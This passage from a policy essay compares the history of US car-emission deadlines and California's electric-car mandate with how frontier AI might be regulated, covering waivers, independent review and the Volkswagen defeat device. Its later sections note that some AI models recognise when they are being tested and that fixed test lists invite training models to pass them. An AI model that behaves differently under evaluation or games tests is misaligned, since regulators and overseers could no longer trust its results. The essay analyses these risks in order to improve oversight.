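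The Act allowed one way out. A manufacturer could ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to suspend a deadline for one year. The EPA could agree only if:

- the delay was essential to the public interest, health or welfare
- the company had made every good-faith effort to comply
- the company had shown that the technology wasn't available
- the National Academy of Sciences had not found otherwise.

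#### The 1973 court case

Several manufacturers applied in 1972. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, held public hearings and rejected their applications that May, predicting that they could comply in time. The companies sued, and in February 1973 the federal appeals court in Washington sent the decision back to him in *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus*.

The court agreed that the companies had to prove that the technology was unavailable. But the National Academy had reported in January 1972 that it wasn't yet available, so the EPA had to show that its own, more optimistic prediction was reliable. The judges found that the EPA hadn't done so.

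They also compared a needless one-year delay, which would add a modest amount of pollution, with a wrongful refusal, which could stop a major manufacturer from selling cars. The judges didn't believe the government would let that happen, since about one American job in seven depended on the industry. They thought it would probably relax the limits at the last minute instead, which would put the companies that had worked hardest to meet them at a disadvantage.

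#### Delays and the catalytic converter

Ruckelshaus granted the one-year delay in April 1973, but he set interim limits of 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons and 15 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, which were still 63% and 56% below 1970 levels. He set tighter limits for California. Congress and the EPA then repeatedly postponed the final deadlines.

| Decision | Hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide due | Nitrogen oxides due |
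|---|---|---|
| Congress, December 1970 | 1975 | 1976 |
| EPA, April and July 1973 | 1976 | 1977 |
| Congress, June 1974, after the oil embargo | 1977 | 1978 |
| EPA, March 1975 | 1978 | 1978 |
| Congress, August 1977 | 1980 and 1981 | 1981, at 1.0 instead of 0.4 |

To meet the interim limits, manufacturers fitted most 1975 cars with catalytic converters, which turn exhaust pollutants into less harmful gases. Lead in petrol ruins converters, so the EPA required large filling stations to sell unleaded fuel from July 1974.

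New cars met the original hydrocarbon limit in the 1980 model year, five years late. They met the carbon monoxide limit in 1981, six years late, though some models had waivers until 1983. Congress had loosened the nitrogen oxide limit to a 75% cut, and the original limit did not take effect until 1994.

Every deadline in the Act slipped, so critics are right that unmet standards come under pressure. But two of the three limits took effect at full strength within about six years, and the third eventually did too. Each delay also came with an interim rule stricter than the pre-1975 one, which is why manufacturers kept improving.

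### California's electric-car mandate

California tried something similar in 1990. Its Air Resources Board ordered the seven largest carmakers to make zero-emission cars, which in practice meant battery cars, 2% of their sales in the state from 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003.

In 1995 a panel of battery experts advised the board that suitable batteries wouldn't be ready by 1998. The next year the board dropped the targets for the years before 2003, and the companies promised to put a few thousand electric cars on the road. It later let manufacturers meet part of the 10% zero-emission requirement with very clean petrol cars. Carmakers sued, and a federal judge blocked the rule in 2002. The board's 2003 revision let companies comply partly by building a small number of hydrogen cars.

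Electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, first passed 10% of new car sales in California in 2021, 18 years after the original deadline. The weakened mandate still had some effect. Companies that sold more electric cars than required could sell credits to those that sold too few, and Tesla earned roughly $130 million this way in 2013, when it badly needed money.

### What made the difference

| | Car emissions | Electric cars | Frontier AI in 2026 |
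|---|---|---|---|
| Where the number stood | In an Act of Congress | In a state agency's regulation | No law sets one |
| How a company got relief | A one-year suspension, after a public hearing | The agency rewrote the rule, after public hearings | The company rewrites its policy and publishes the change |
| Technical route | Converters already worked in laboratories | Batteries were too heavy and expensive | Partial for security and monitoring, none for proving that a model won't scheme |
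| Who judged feasibility | The EPA, the National Academy and a court | The agency and its battery panel | Mostly the company, with some invited reviewers |

Having a technical way to meet the standard probably mattered most. California also had public hearings and expert advice, but it weakened its mandate much further because no battery could do the job at a reasonable price. Buyers also hardly noticed a catalytic converter but had to choose an electric car, so carmakers could blame their customers. Two cases are too few to show exactly how much each feature contributed.

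The fixed number in the Act helped because the EPA couldn't abandon it. The EPA could grant extensions of one year at a time, and after that the companies had to persuade Congress in public. The agency that wrote the electric-car rule could rewrite it, and did so whenever the rule became awkward. AI companies' own rules are weaker still, since the people who would lose money from a rule can change it. Neither California nor New York has passed a law that forbids a release, as California's SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act would have done.

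AI gets some independent review. Such review matters because METR gave a figure of 1.97 for the speed-up, while the public report said only that it was below two. But METR reviewed the report by agreement with Anthropic, which could redact non-public information, and no law gives weight to METR's conclusion. By contrast, the National Academy's opinion was one of the legal conditions for a suspension.

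Legislators could supply a numerical limit, a waiver procedure and an independent judge within a year. They can't supply a technical route to compliance or a test as good as the one for exhaust, which measured emissions in grams. That test showed in late 1972 that a Honda engine met the 1975 limits without a catalytic converter, which made it harder for Detroit automakers to call those limits impossible. If an AI company claimed to have met a limit of 1 in 10,000, its rivals could dispute the estimate.

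A threat to refuse approval would be more believable from AI regulators than it was from Ruckelshaus. Refusing to certify 1975 cars would have closed factories, whereas developers refused approval for a new AI model could keep selling their old ones. This advantage would last at least until investors and customers depend on each new model as heavily as Detroit depended on each year's cars.

### When a fixed standard rewards paperwork

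A standard that never changes has its own dangers. The legal limit on nitrogen oxide emissions had stayed the same for years, and Volkswagen's diesel cars met it on paper. In 2015 the EPA announced that Volkswagen had programmed the cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less during it. On the road, they released up to 40 times the limit. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring the cars' exhaust while driving them.

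Some AI models already recognise tests without being programmed to. A law that fixed a list of tests in advance would also give developers a reason to train models to pass them. After xAI's coding model exceeded the honesty limit, the company released a model that scored 49%, just under the limit. The lower score may reflect a real improvement, but a score so close to the limit is weak evidence of one.

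Fixed rules can also take up the time of people who might otherwise improve safety. Anthropic found that testing every three months made its teams prioritize frequent evaluations. It later dropped fixed lists of safeguards for future models as "overly rigid", and now asks what sort of argument a developer should be able to make. But a friendly reader may accept a bad argument. Gallagher points to the separate framework that Anthropic wrote for California's law, which defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic complies with it.

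Achievable goals do get results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal, set in February 2026, of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which rewards people for finding them. The company was only moderately confident that it could do this by January 2027, but it met the goal in October 2026. A law containing only such goals would be easy to defend and would survive, but companies could meet all of them without anyone knowing whether the yearly risk was below 1 in 10,000.

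A better law would set the acceptable risk and name the body that judges it, but let the required evidence change as the science improves. Gallagher suggests a model from accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it, so that companies don't write the rules their auditors apply. The body could also choose tests without telling developers in advance and check models in use, as researchers did when they tested Volkswagen cars on the road.

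If legislators copied the 1970 Act for the invented application, the limit of 1 in 10,000 would stay in the statute and the developer would ask for a one-year suspension. It could easily show that no one knows how to meet the limit, but showing that the delay served the public would be much harder, because its model's risk might be 100 times the limit. The judges in 1973 thought a mistaken suspension would do modest harm, but nobody can assume that about a model that might cause a catastrophe. The regulator could still suspend the limit for supervised testing inside the company while customers stayed on older models. Any longer delay would need a new vote in the legislature.
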